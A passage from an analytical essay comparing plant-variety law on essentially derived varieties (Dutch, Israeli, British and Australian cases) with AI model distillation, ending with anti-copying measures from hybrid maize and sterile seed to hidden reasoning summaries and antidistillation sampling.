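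Ghijsen (2023), in *Text for the EDV slides, seminar 22 March 2023*, a talk published by the growers' association AIPH, recommended the records of the drafting meetings as a guide to what the text was meant to do. The records contain evidence for both sides. Joël Guiard, who chaired UPOV's technical committee, reviewed them for the 2013 seminar and found that breeders had worried about mutants and repeated backcrosses that changed only features of minor importance to a variety's value, which favours a narrow rule. But at the 1991 conference, Japan proposed wording that referred to "a very small number of modifications", and the British delegate objected that a few modifications might have a large effect. The final text contains no such wording, which favours the 2023 guidance.

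### Who has rights along a chain of varieties

Suppose Breeder 1 develops an apple, A, by crossing and selection. Breeder 2 finds a redder mutant of A in an orchard and registers it as B. Breeder 3 later finds a mutant of B that ripens two weeks earlier and registers it as C. The treaty also covers varieties derived through an intermediate variety, so C is essentially derived from A if it still meets the definition when compared with A. Breeder 1 then has rights in both B and C.

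Breeder 2 has no rights in C, because an essentially derived variety like B can't be an initial variety. Krieger, De Keyser and De Riek (2020) explain in *Do New Breeding Techniques in Ornamentals and Fruits Lead to Essentially Derived Varieties?* that the drafters wanted to avoid "dependency pyramids", in which each breeder would owe something to everyone earlier in the chain. The drafters wanted to reward the person who had done the crossing and selection, not those who derived varieties from that work.

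If all three breeders have protected their varieties, a nursery needs these consents to sell the trees:

| Variety sold | While A is protected | After A's protection ends |
|---|---|---|
| A | Breeder 1 | Nobody |
| B | Breeders 1 and 2 | Breeder 2 |
| C | Breeders 1 and 3 | Breeder 3 |

Suppose A's right runs from 2010 to 2035 and B's from 2020 to 2045. In 2030 the nursery needs permission from both breeders to sell B, and neither breeder can sell it without the other's permission. From 2036 the nursery needs only Breeder 2's permission. B is still essentially derived from A, because its origin hasn't changed, but it no longer legally depends on A. If Breeder 2 had never registered B, the nursery would have needed only Breeder 1's permission through 2035, and after that anyone could have sold B.

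The chain also applies only in countries where the initial variety is protected. If Breeder 1 protected A in France but not in Chile, a Chilean nursery can sell B in Chile without Breeder 1's permission. Under Israeli law, if the owner of the initial variety refuses a licence on reasonable terms, a public council can grant one and set the payment.

### The Dutch and Israeli rulings on gypsophila

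Florists use gypsophila, a plant with many tiny flowers, to fill out bouquets. Danziger, an Israeli flower company, owned a very successful gypsophila variety sold as Million Stars. The Dutch company Astée Flowers sold another, Blancanieves. Danziger told growers that Blancanieves was essentially derived from Million Stars, and Astée asked a court in The Hague to stop Danziger from saying so.

Danziger's DNA tests gave Blancanieves and Million Stars a genetic similarity of 0.944 in one comparison and 0.937 in another. Astée's test gave 0.822. The official examination of Blancanieves had found that it differed from Million Stars in 17 of 21 listed characteristics. Danziger replied that these differences came wholly or mainly from the act of derivation, because the breeder of Blancanieves had treated plants to multiply their chromosomes.

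In *Danziger v. Astée*, a judge made a provisional order against Danziger in 2002, the district court confirmed the order in 2005, and the Hague Court of Appeal rejected Danziger's appeal on 29 December 2009. The appeal judges doubted that the DNA method had sampled the whole genome reliably. They also adopted the "one or very few" test for differences in the plants themselves. Nine of the 17 differences concerned the plant's structure and the form of its flowers, which affect the value of a cut flower, so Blancanieves was not essentially derived.

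Danziger had also sued in Tel Aviv, in February 2003, over the growing of Blancanieves in Israel. In *Danziger v. Azolay*, the Tel Aviv District Court found that Blancanieves was essentially derived from Million Stars. It banned the use of Blancanieves in Israel and scheduled a hearing on damages. *Presentation on Court Decision on Essentially Derived Varieties in Israel* (Gabrieli, 2013) mentions no appeal.

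The DNA evidence in Tel Aviv was also contradictory. A Dutch laboratory working for Danziger found strong similarity, while one working for Astée used the same method and found none. But Danziger's laboratory had also tested the plants that the breeder of Blancanieves named as its parents, and concluded that they could not be its parents. Under cross-examination, the breeder admitted that at least one of them was not a parent. Israeli law requires the accused to prove independent origin once the accuser has shown genetic conformity, and Astée could not prove it.

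The two courts asked different questions about the same plants. The judges in The Hague counted the differences and found too many for Blancanieves to be essentially derived from Million Stars. The Tel Aviv court rejected the idea that the rule covers only rare cases with a single difference in appearance, and wanted an explanation for the similarity. An inaccurate pedigree is good evidence that Million Stars was used in breeding Blancanieves, but it has no bearing on whether a plant with 17 differences still has the essential characteristics of the original, which is the point on which Danziger lost in the Netherlands.

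Dutch judges have found for the first breeder in clearer cases. In the freesia dispute, DNA tests showed no difference between Mercurius and Ricastor, and the seller of Mercurius offered no competing test. In 2008 the court ordered it to stop selling the flower. Danziger itself won a provisional order in 2007 against Biological Industries, which sold a small-flowered gypsophila called Bambino. Bambino's genetic similarity to Million Stars was 0.91. Biological Industries said it had never used Million Stars and pointed to at least nine differences in appearance, but the judge did not believe the denial and thought the differences small or irrelevant. Biological Industries appealed, but the companies settled in 2010, after the Blancanieves ruling and before the appeal was decided. The "one or very few" test might well have reversed the result.

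### The British ruling on mandarins

No British court had applied the concept until Mellor's judgment of 12 March 2026. The case concerned Nadorcott, an easily peeled mandarin. In 1985 the Moroccan researcher who discovered it sent budwood, the shoots used for grafting, to the University of California, Riverside. Researchers there later irradiated wood grown from it to produce a tree whose fruit would never have seeds, which they named Tang Gold. The company that owns the rights in Nadorcott sued Asda and its importer for selling Tang Gold fruit in Britain.

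Asda did not dispute that Tang Gold came from Nadorcott, so the case needed no DNA evidence. The two sides also agreed that the varieties differed in only two characteristics and that the radiation had caused both. Unlike Nadorcott, Tang Gold produces almost no fertile pollen, and its fruit stays seedless even when bees bring pollen from a compatible variety. A scientist who worked on Tang Gold had compared it to last year's car with better fuel economy.

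Mellor decided that Tang Gold was not essentially derived from Nadorcott, although on the European wording, or on Krieger's reading of the treaty, it looks like a simple case of essential derivation. He judged the two characteristics, seediness and fertile pollen, by their importance to growers. Nadorcott fruit is seedless if the trees receive only their own pollen, so growers must cover them with nets or plant them up to two or three kilometres from other citrus. Growers of Tang Gold don't need nets and can plant where they like. Mellor concluded that both characteristics were essential to Nadorcott and that Tang Gold had not retained them.

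Mellor accepted that Tang Gold met the conformity condition, because the radiation had caused both differences, but found that it failed on the "retaining" phrase. So that neither phrase would be redundant, he held that derivation may add essential characteristics to those of the initial variety but may not remove any. He called the concept a "narrow extension" of the breeder's right and noted that a court applying the European regulation might decide differently.

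Mellor's distinction between adding and removing a characteristic is hard to apply, because breeders can often describe the same change either way. Tang Gold's change can be described as losing fertility or as gaining reliable seedlessness. A wheat that acquires rust resistance has also lost its susceptibility to rust. A slightly paler mutant of a red rose, a typical target of the 1991 rule, might escape it in Britain if a court decided that the original's deeper red was essential. The ruling gives someone who alters a protected variety a reason to change a feature that buyers or growers care about. That may be good policy, since such changes are more useful than a spot on a leaf, but it means the first breeder gets nothing from a mutant that shares every other characteristic of the original.

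Nador Cott Protection could still try to have the decision overturned. NIPC Law's *Plant Varieties*, a barrister's summary of the case, mentions no appeal.

### The Australian registrar's decisions

In Australia, the owner of an initial variety can ask the plant rights registrar to declare that another variety is essentially derived from it. The fee was 800 Australian dollars in 2013. Either side can then ask a tribunal or the Federal Court to review the decision. The registrar, Doug Waterhouse, told UPOV's 2013 seminar about two claims by the owner of Sir Walter, a popular lawn grass.

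The first claim was against a grass called B12, in 2005. Its internodes, the lengths of stem between leaf joints, averaged 50.4 millimetres, compared with 57.1 for Sir Walter. Sir Walter's owner called the difference cosmetic. B12's breeder presented turf research suggesting that shorter internodes help grass form a dense mat and survive being walked on. The registrar accepted this and rejected the claim.

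In the second case, in 2007, DNA analysis done for the owner of Sir Walter could not distinguish that variety from a grass called Kings Pride. But Kings Pride had longer runners. The registrar again found the difference important, so didn't need to decide whether Kings Pride came from Sir Walter.

These decisions show how much the Australian test depends on the word "important". Stems a few millimetres shorter were enough for B12, and in Kings Pride longer growth also counted. A breeder who can cite a practical use for a small difference has a good chance of escaping the rule, even if the plants are genetically indistinguishable.

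### Why so few cases are brought

Courts had considered essential derivation only a handful of times in the 35 years before Mellor's judgment. In most countries the plant rights office has no role, so a breeder who suspects derivation has to sue. Waterhouse thought breeders held back mainly because they were unsure what the law meant. Krieger and colleagues likewise blame complex facts and ambiguous statutes. With so few cases, judges have little chance to clarify the law, so it stays uncertain.

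Lawsuits can also outlast a variety's commercial life. The Dutch dispute over Blancanieves took seven years. The owner of Nadorcott sued over Tang Gold in Spain in 2008 and had no trial date 17 years later. In its South African case, begun in 2014, the parties were still exchanging documents in September 2025.

Many disputes end privately. Overdijk, who acted as a lawyer in all three Dutch cases, says others settled before a ruling. Bird & Bird says disputes in the plant trade's specialised supply chains often stay out of court. Some of the gap also reflects the law's limited reach. The US Plant Patent Act, which ornamental and fruit breeders there use most, had no rule on essential derivation when Krieger and colleagues wrote.

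The rule may have a considerable effect despite the small number of lawsuits. Krieger and colleagues think breeders have become more careful to avoid disputes, and maize breeders in the United States and France have agreed on zones of genetic distance that help them keep clear of competitors' lines. Attendees at UPOV's 2019 seminar were also told that the rule influences which varieties companies decide to breed. Nobody can count the copies that breeders decided not to make, so the size of this effect is unknown.

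### Proposals for reform

The proposals differ mainly in whom they would favour. CIOPORA wants the rule to cover every mutant or other single-parent variety, however much it differs from its parent. It would also cover a variety bred by crossing if the breeder designed it to get round a protected variety and changed only insignificant characteristics. Overdijk pointed out that this would bring ordinary crosses within the rule, which may go further than the drafters intended. The 2023 guidance gave CIOPORA much of what it wanted on single-parent varieties, but Mellor's ruling shows that a national court can still apply the rule narrowly.

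Manno prefers the Australian definition because he thinks it gives breeders more certainty. Michael Kock, a Swiss patent attorney, proposed something similar in 2021, with a white zone for varieties that are clearly not essentially derived, a black zone for those that clearly are, and a grey zone for courts to decide case by case. Breeders whose varieties fall in the white or black zone would avoid a lawsuit. But hard cases, such as Tang Gold, would probably fall in the grey zone, where breeders would be as uncertain as they are now.

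Overdijk asked for clearer definitions of "predominantly derived" and "essential". He also asked whether a breeder must physically use the initial variety or could create an essentially derived one from its genetic information alone, which the treaty leaves open. The Tel Aviv court assumed that the accuser must show use of the initial variety and treated genetic similarity as circumstantial evidence of that use.

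Governments could abolish the concept of essential derivation and require larger differences before granting a right to a new variety. A rival who added a spot to an apple leaf would then have no new variety to sell. Some participants preparing the 1991 Act suggested a version of this, in which examiners would test distinctness only on characteristics linked to a variety's value. The idea failed because a characteristic's importance depends on how people use the plant and can change over time. The same objection applies to the "essential characteristics" in the rule the drafters adopted. Abolition would also leave breeders with no claim over a mutant that differed in a valuable way, and such mutants were one of the main reasons for the rule.

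Another option considered before 1991 was to give the first breeder a right to payment instead of a veto when the new variety was a substantial improvement. Tang Gold could then have stayed on sale while the owner of Nadorcott received a share of the proceeds. Deciding what counts as a substantial improvement is no easier than deciding what is essential, but a court's mistake would have cost the losing side only some money. Under the present rule, a mistake can shut the second breeder out of the market entirely or leave the first with nothing.

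## Whether a distilled model can be called essentially derived

The plant rule assumes that a derived variety inherits its genome from the initial one. A model's closest equivalent to a genome is its weights, and a distilled student inherits none of its teacher's weights.

Several models are documented as distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained six of them itself, starting from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training another, s1.1-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using R1's reasoning traces and answers to 1,000 questions. R1 has 671 billion parameters and s1.1-32B has about 32 billion, so s1.1-32B could not hold R1's weights.

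### The three conditions applied to models

Distillation fails the condition of predominant derivation. If we treat weights as the equivalent of genes, s1.1-32B comes predominantly from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so Alibaba would have a claim and R1's developer would not, even though the researchers used R1 specifically for its reasoning. The condition suits fine-tuning much better, because a developer who downloads a model and trains it a little further has made something like a mutant of a plant variety.

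The derived variety must also be clearly distinguishable from the initial one. Most student models easily meet this condition, because they differ from their teachers in size, wording and test scores. In plant law the condition separates derived varieties from copies, and it could do the same for models. Renaming a downloaded model, or storing its weights at lower precision, only produces a copy. But plant examiners work from lists of characteristics for each crop, and there is no equivalent examination for models.

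A student model can conform to its teacher's essential characteristics in some of its abilities. If a company sells a model for its reasoning, solving hard mathematics problems would surely count as essential. Running costs might count too. The student s1.1-32B has about a twentieth of R1's parameters and needs much less memory. Its makers could call this an important difference, as the breeder of the Australian grass B12 did with that grass's shorter internodes.

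The exception for differences that result from the act of derivation is hard to apply to a student model. Unlike a mutant plant, a student differs from its teacher mainly because it started as a different model, and training on the teacher's answers reduces the differences.

### How much a student gains from its teacher

Muennighoff's team started with 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could answer, then chose 1,000 covering 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning traces. They trained their original model, s1-32B, on answers from Google's Gemini, which took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. For s1.1-32B, they kept the questions and training procedure but replaced Gemini's answers with R1's.

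The student's gain can be expressed as a share of the gap in scores between its starting model and its teacher. If the starting model scores *B*, the student *S* and the teacher *T*, the share is (*S* − *B*) / (*T* − *B*). The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1.1-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 84.0 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 78% |
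| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 26.7 | 56.7 | 79.8 | 56% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 49.0 | 60.6 | 71.5 | 52% |

The AIME figure is imprecise, because that test has only 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points. More data may add little. DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter student learned from about 800,000 examples, yet scored 94.3 on MATH500 and 62.1 on GPQA Diamond, almost the same as s1.1-32B. (*s1* prints two different AIME 2024 scores for it, 72.6 and 58.3.)

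It is harder to say how much of the gain came from R1, because much of the ability may already have been in Qwen. The training set was tiny, and an automatic grader judged only 63 percent of R1's answers in it correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's own account of the model, also concludes that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, which further training can draw out.

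But the choice of teacher mattered. Changing from Gemini's answers to R1's, with everything else the same, raised the student's score on AIME 2025 from 26.7 to 50.0 percent. The choice of questions also mattered. When Muennighoff and colleagues selected 1,000 questions at random, or by length or variety alone, the resulting models did about 30 percent worse on AIME 2024 on average. So the student's score depended on Alibaba's base model, DeepSeek's answers and the researchers' own selection, and nobody can divide the credit exactly among them.

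Results for smaller students vary widely. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on sets of about 1,000 answers from three teachers. For one set of questions, training on answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B raised Qwen2.5-3B's MATH500 score from 39.8 to 53.4, while answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct raised it only to 42.6. Five of the 24 students failed to improve on both of the mathematics tests the team used.

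A student can also do worse than a comparable model that had no such teacher. On *TIME* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning about time, DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student scored 3.36 percent below Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at extracting times from a text and 8.16 percent below it at locating events. *TIME* suggests that reasoning models may overthink after looking something up incorrectly.

All these students are small by late-2026 standards, and most of the tests are in mathematics, where a developer can easily recognise a good answer. The results may not hold for leading models or for other kinds of work.

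### Judging by lineage or by function

One way to adapt the plant rule is to judge a model by its lineage. A court would decide whether most of what went into the model, meaning its starting weights and training text, came from one earlier model. This test is close to the plant rule, and a court could often apply it using the developer's training records.

On this reading, s1.1-32B is plainly not derived from R1. In Rawat and colleagues' sample, R1's answers to questions from the same set averaged about 5,100 words, so 1,000 of them would total about five million words. DeepSeek trained V3-Base, the model underlying R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). If Alibaba used a similar amount for Qwen, R1's answers made up less than a millionth of the text used to train s1.1-32B.

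The best objection to judging by lineage is that it would clear almost every distiller. At 5,100 words each, even the 16 million exchanges Anthropic has alleged would equal only about one percent of V3-Base's training text. A company with its own base model could copy a rival's most valuable ability without its model coming close to being predominantly derived from the rival's. The amount of text is also a poor measure of its value, since s1.1-32B gained 30 points on AIME 2024 after training on five million words.

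The alternative is to judge by function. A model would be essentially derived if its developer trained it on another model's outputs and those outputs supplied most of the abilities that make it worth using. The second condition is needed because a model can be traced to a teacher that contributed little to it. Rawat and colleagues could identify a student's teacher when the student had trained on just 32 answers, which can hardly have supplied most of its abilities. Without the first condition, a developer could be liable merely for building a model as good as someone else's.

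But judging by function gives developers rights over abilities, and no one should own an ability such as solving equations. Requiring proof that the teacher was used only partly answers this objection. Two companies could sell equally good mathematics models, and one would need a rival's consent because of how it trained its model. A court would also have to decide how much of the student's ability came from the teacher. Anyone can test s1.1-32B against its starting model because Alibaba published that model's weights, but a company that starts from a private model can prevent outsiders from making the comparison.

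Plant law has a similar tension. Janis and Smith (2007), in *Technological Change and the Design of Plant Variety Protection Regimes*, argued that its rules were based on plants' observable characteristics, while breeders increasingly described plants by their genes. They thought the essential derivation rule had helped the law adapt but was unlikely to be satisfactory in the long run. They also warned that specialised rights easily become obsolete because legislators build current technical assumptions into them.

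A definition based on inherited weights would already be out of date. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) used an AI system to trace the published origins of four models (Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3). It found 350 verified links that involved operations on training data, such as generating, rewriting or filtering it, and only 28 that involved weights.

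It is nevertheless more faithful to the plant rule to read it as a test of lineage, and on that reading ordinary distillation is not essential derivation. A legislator who wants to cover distillation should openly write a new rule that tests function and requires proof of use, instead of relying on the plant definition, which its drafters did not design for that purpose.

### Six cases

The two readings agree about the easier cases and disagree mainly about students with one dominant teacher.

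| Case | By lineage | By function |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune of downloaded weights | Derived from the downloaded model | Derived, unless later training supplied most of its value |
| Student trained on one teacher's answers | Not derived from the teacher | Derived if the answers supplied most of its value |
| Student of several teachers | Not derived from any teacher | Usually not derived |
| Student of a student | Not derived from the original teacher | Derived only if most of the value survives both steps |
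| Model trained on web text containing model outputs | Not derived | Not derived |
| Two models made alike by the same public data | Not derived | Not derived |

s1.1-32B was made by fine-tuning downloaded Qwen weights on R1's outputs. It derives from Qwen by lineage, but which model it derives from by function depends on which abilities count as essential, since its command of language comes mainly from Qwen and part of its skill at competition mathematics comes from R1. The two companies could not both have a claim under the plant rule because, as UPOV notes, predominant derivation implies a single initial variety.

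**A student trained on one teacher's answers.** If buyers choose s1.1-32B for competition mathematics, there is a reasonable case, judged by function, that it derives from R1. The case would be stronger if Qwen, its base model, had scored close to zero in that subject. If buyers choose it as a general assistant, the case is weak. Judged by lineage, the verdict would change only for a student that started from random weights and learned entirely from one teacher, because it would have no other source. None of R1's students mentioned here started from random weights.

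**Models with several teachers.** X-Coder-SFT-Qwen3-8B, a programming model, was trained on answers from several reasoning models, including R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B. The prompts came from OpenAI's o3-mini. Unless one teacher supplied most of the improvement, no teacher's owner has a claim. A wheat bred from two parents is treated the same way. However, this rule also means that a company copying three rivals' models equally would owe nothing to any of them. A legislator could depart from the plant rule and require the company to split a payment among the three.

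**Indirect distillation.** Adhikesaven and colleagues found that the training data for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super includes a set of mathematics problems and solutions written partly by a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. That set is one of hundreds of sources, so Nemotron is not essentially derived from R1 on either reading.

A purer chain would be harder to judge. Suppose a student closes 56 percent of the gap between its base model and its teacher, as s1.1-32B did on AIME 2024, and a second student, starting from the same base model, closes 56 percent of the gap to the first. The second has closed 0.56 × 0.56, or about 31 percent, of the gap to the original teacher. If the law required closing more than half of that gap, only the first student would be essentially derived.

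**A model trained on web text that contains model outputs.** DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding synthetic data. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, from which V3-Base may have learned indirectly. If that account is complete, V3-Base is not essentially derived from an OpenAI model, because the answers were scattered through a huge collection and nobody could show that they supplied most of its abilities. The verdict would be different if a developer had someone post the answers online in order to collect them.

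Two models can be alike because they were trained on the same public data, which is the equivalent of convergent breeding. GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, appears in 43 training links and 25 evaluation links in the records that Adhikesaven and colleagues assembled. Two developers who train on it may get similar scores without using each other's models. Two student models distilled from the same teacher may also resemble each other, like plants from the same cross, though neither derives from the other.

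A distilled model can be called essentially derived because of its function only if the test also requires that its developer used the original model. Janis and Smith point out that infringing a plant right, like infringing copyright, requires access to the protected material, whereas someone who invents the same thing independently can still infringe a patent. They noted that plant law did not explicitly address independent creation, and that the question would arise if a breeder could assemble a whole variety gene by gene. It already arises for AI models, because developers often produce models with similar abilities by different routes.

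### Whether a frontier model can be an initial model

An initial variety may have ancestors, as long as it is not essentially derived. A frontier model trained on the writing of millions of people can therefore be an initial model under either reading, and so can a model that learned a little from several rivals. Sokhansanj complains that AI companies freely used other people's work, which is a reason to doubt that they deserve new rights but doesn't make their models essentially derived from another model.

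R1 is harder to classify. It is an initial model by lineage, since DeepSeek built it on its own V3-Base, but whether it is one by function depends on where its reasoning ability came from. Guo and colleagues report that an experimental version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME 2024 through reinforcement learning. At this stage, the team gave it no worked solutions, and a program rewarded correct final answers and proper formatting. This is good evidence that DeepSeek developed much of the ability itself, although V3-Base had already been trained on a great deal of mathematical reasoning from the web.

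Rawat and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary. Their test ranked OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview near the top of the possible teachers for R1. They call these results preliminary because the test assumes a single teacher and the candidates may have learned from one another. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the study. If a court found R1 essentially derived from o1, DeepSeek would have no rights over s1.1-32B. OpenAI might have those rights instead, even though the researchers who made s1.1-32B took their answers from R1.

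The same test ranked R1 as the most likely teacher of QwQ-32B, which Alibaba released two months after R1. So R1 may have learned from an early QwQ model and then taught a later one. A court can order models by release date, but it would struggle to decide which company originated an ability that may have passed back and forth between them.

Requiring a clean pedigree would also penalise developers who disclose more. Adhikesaven and colleagues studied four models and found that between 75 and 82 percent of the verified links led to material from outside the developer's own organisation. They chose models whose developers publish a lot about them, and they warn that another model may appear independent only because its developer discloses less. Companies that keep their training data secret would therefore look like the best candidates for protection. A fairer condition would exclude only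 a model that owes most of its value to one other model, and would require any company claiming rights to disclose its own use of rivals' outputs.

### What could be carried over from the plant rule

**Rights over indirect students.** A statute could give the owner of an initial model rights over indirect students as well as direct ones. Otherwise, a company could train an intermediate student, use it to train the model it intended to sell, and owe the owner nothing. Owners can try to do something similar by contract. Meta's Llama 3 licence forbids using the model's outputs to improve most other large language models. SmolLM3's developers trained it on mathematical web pages chosen by a small classifier, which had learned from Llama's ratings of educational value. Adhikesaven and colleagues consider it an open question whether the licence covers such indirect use. Under the test of function,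 it would not be covered, because Llama helped to sort the pages but did not write them.

In practice, developers may not know what their models have inherited. The recorded chains were up to eight steps long, and the models' own developers had not known about some of the links. American plant law offers a partial solution. Janis and Smith cite a 2006 appeals court ruling that someone who dispenses protected seed without permission is liable only if they had notice that it was protected. A rule for models could similarly require a model's owner to label its outputs or warn the developer before making a claim. Developers can act on such information. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes Olmo 3, rebuilt one mathematics dataset using Alibaba's Qwen3 instead of Llama.

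If only the initial model's owner had rights over later students, a developer at the end of an eight-step chain would need consent from at most one other company. DeepSeek, for example, would have no separate claim over students of its distilled models. This part of the plant rule is easy to write and would prevent a great deal of litigation. However, a company that distilled a general model and then added an important medical skill through its own research would have no claim against someone who distilled that skill from its model. Lawmakers could avoid this by treating the improved model as an initial one if the company's own work had supplied most of its value.

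A twenty-year term of protection would be far too long for models that competitors can overtake within months. A year or two from release might cover most of a model's commercial life, after which anyone could sell students trained on its outputs. Since the plant rule allows breeding from protected varieties, a competitor could train its student during the term and release it the day after the term ended. Such a rule would do little for a government worried about military use, because an army could use the student before it went on sale.

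Lawmakers would also have to decide what to do about existing student models. UPOV suggests that a country adopting the plant rule can exempt derived varieties that were already common knowledge when the new law took effect. The same exemption would make sense for R1's early students, because people have been downloading their weights since 2025 and no law could now recall them.

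## Making copying harder at the source

Breeders and AI companies also try to prevent copying by selling products that serve buyers well but give rivals little they can use to make a copy. Maize breeders have had the most success, because hybrid maize loses much of its yield when a farmer replants the harvested grain.

### Hybrid seed and secret parent lines

To make a hybrid, a breeder first self-pollinates maize for several generations, until each line breeds true. These inbred lines are short and yield poorly, but crossing two unrelated ones produces tall, uniform, high-yielding plants, an effect called hybrid vigour.

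Where one parent carries two copies of a gene variant, AA, and the other carries aa, every hybrid plant is Aa. But when the hybrids pollinate one another, a quarter of their offspring are AA, half are Aa and a quarter are aa. Losing half the mixed pairs removes roughly half the hybrid's yield advantage over its parents. If a hybrid yields 10 tonnes a hectare and its parents average 4, a farmer who replants the grain can expect about 7 tonnes. The replanted crop also varies in height and ripens unevenly, so most commercial growers would rather buy new seed.

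Hybrid seed's protection against copying never expires and doesn't depend on legal enforcement. Farmers accept it because the cross that makes the seed hard to copy also increases yield. Rivals can't reproduce the hybrid by planting it either. They need both inbred parents, which the seed company never sells.

Many crops can't be protected this way. Growers multiply roses and apples from cuttings, which are genetically identical to the original plant. Wheat and soya pollinate themselves, so hybrid seed is expensive to make, and farmers can replant ordinary varieties with little loss. Researchers have engineered hybrid rice that produces seed genetically identical to itself. If that becomes practical on farms, hybrids will lose their natural protection.

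Seeds of the secret parent lines can also end up in the bags sold to farmers. A company plants its two lines in neighbouring rows and removes the tassels, the male flowers, from one of them, so that only the other line can pollinate it. Workers always miss a few tassels. Those plants pollinate themselves, and their seeds, which are copies of the parent line, go into the bags with the hybrid seed. In a farmer's field they grow into short, weak plants that stand out among the tall hybrids, and anyone who finds one and self-pollinates it has the line. Holden's founder got several of Pioneer's lines this way.

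The line that supplies the pollen is safer, because companies usually cut down its rows before harvest. But a laboratory can infer much of its genetic make-up by comparing the hybrid with the other parent. If the hybrid is Aa and the known parent is AA, the missing parent must have contributed the a. A rival can then use the inferred make-up as a breeding target, even without seed from the missing parent.

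### Seed sterility

In March 1998 Delta and Pine Land, an American cotton seed company, and the US Department of Agriculture obtained a patent on a way to stop farmers replanting crops such as cotton. Critics named it Terminator. The design added three genes. The first would make a toxin late in the seed's development, but a stretch of DNA blocked it. The second made an enzyme that could cut out the block, and the third kept the enzyme switched off.

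The company could therefore multiply the seed normally. Just before selling it, the company would soak the seed in an antibiotic that switched on the enzyme, which would remove the block. The farmer's crop would produce a normal harvest, but the toxin would kill the embryos in the new seeds, so none would germinate.

No company ever sold such seed. Farmers' groups and development organisations objected that many poor farmers depend on saved seed, and feared that pollen from sterile crops would ruin some of the seed on neighbouring farms. Monsanto, which was then trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, promised in October 1999 not to commercialise the technology. In 2000 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended that governments not approve field tests until they had better evidence of the risks. India's plant variety law of 2001 refuses registration to varieties that contain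 the technology.

Sterile seed would also have overridden the limits that legislators had placed on breeders' rights. The 1991 UPOV treaty lets countries allow farmers to replant protected varieties on their own land, and the breeder's exemption lets competitors cross them. A toxin gene would have blocked both uses, even after the right expired. The same objection applies to any technical measure that prevents training on a model's answers, because it would block a university team that has permission as well as a rival laboratory.

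### Hiding the reasoning

A reasoning trace gives a student model much more to learn from than a final answer does. A provider can sell the answer and keep the trace, much as a seed company sells hybrid seed and keeps the parent lines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now return only summaries of their models' reasoning, according to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026).

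Anthropic also summarises some of the text that its Fable 5 model writes between actions when it works as an agent, such as an explanation of why it is about to open a file. A smaller model, Haiku 4.5, rewrites passages of 50 to 500 tokens as shorter paraphrases. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report, describes how Anthropic tested both kinds of summary by fine-tuning base models on transcripts from real use. The summaries clearly reduced these models' gains in coding and offensive hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

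Summaries make it harder for honest customers to trace the cause of a wrong answer. A developer complained in a forum post, *Fable 5 as an agent*, that only the text at the end of a turn was guaranteed to arrive as the model wrote it, and that customers could not opt out. The developer found an explanation in Amazon's user guide but not in Anthropic's documentation. In an announcement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic had said that its interventions against distillation would be visible to users.

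### Changing outputs so that they teach less

Antidistillation sampling is the closest thing to sterile seed. The customer gets a usable answer, but a student model trained on many such answers learns little or gets worse. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this by changing how the teacher model picks each token.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, *p*, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Antidistillation sampling first gives each token a new score:

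score = (log *p*) / *τ* + *λΔ*

The temperature, *τ*, controls how random the choice is. *Δ* estimates how much training on that token would harm a student, and *λ* sets the weight of that harm. The model picks each token with a probability proportional to e<sup>score</sup>. Suppose *τ* is 1 and the teacher is choosing between "so", at 55 percent, and "thus", at 45 percent. If *λΔ* is −0.3 for "so" and +0.3 for "thus", the probabilities become about 40 and 60 percent. A reader would hardly notice, but thousands of such changes can add up in a training set.

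The provider doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so it estimates *Δ* with a small stand-in called a proxy. Training the proxy separately on every possible token would take far too long. Savani and colleagues instead make a second copy of the proxy and shift its parameters slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics. They then compare the probabilities that the two copies give to each token:

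*Δ* ≈ (log *p*<sub>worse copy</sub> − log *p*<sub>original copy</sub>) / *ε*

Here *ε* is the size of the shift. A token that the worse copy favours would push a student in the same bad direction.

The team tested the method on mathematics problems, using one of DeepSeek's distilled models as the teacher, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student. Training on the teacher's traces made the student less accurate than before, even though the teacher still answered 70 percent of the problems correctly. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect only when the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20 percent.

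*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that antidistillation sampling took about three and a half times as long as ordinary generation and needed nearly twice the peak memory, because the proxy has to run alongside the teacher. Some traces switched language halfway or contained meaningless fragments, even when the final answer was right.

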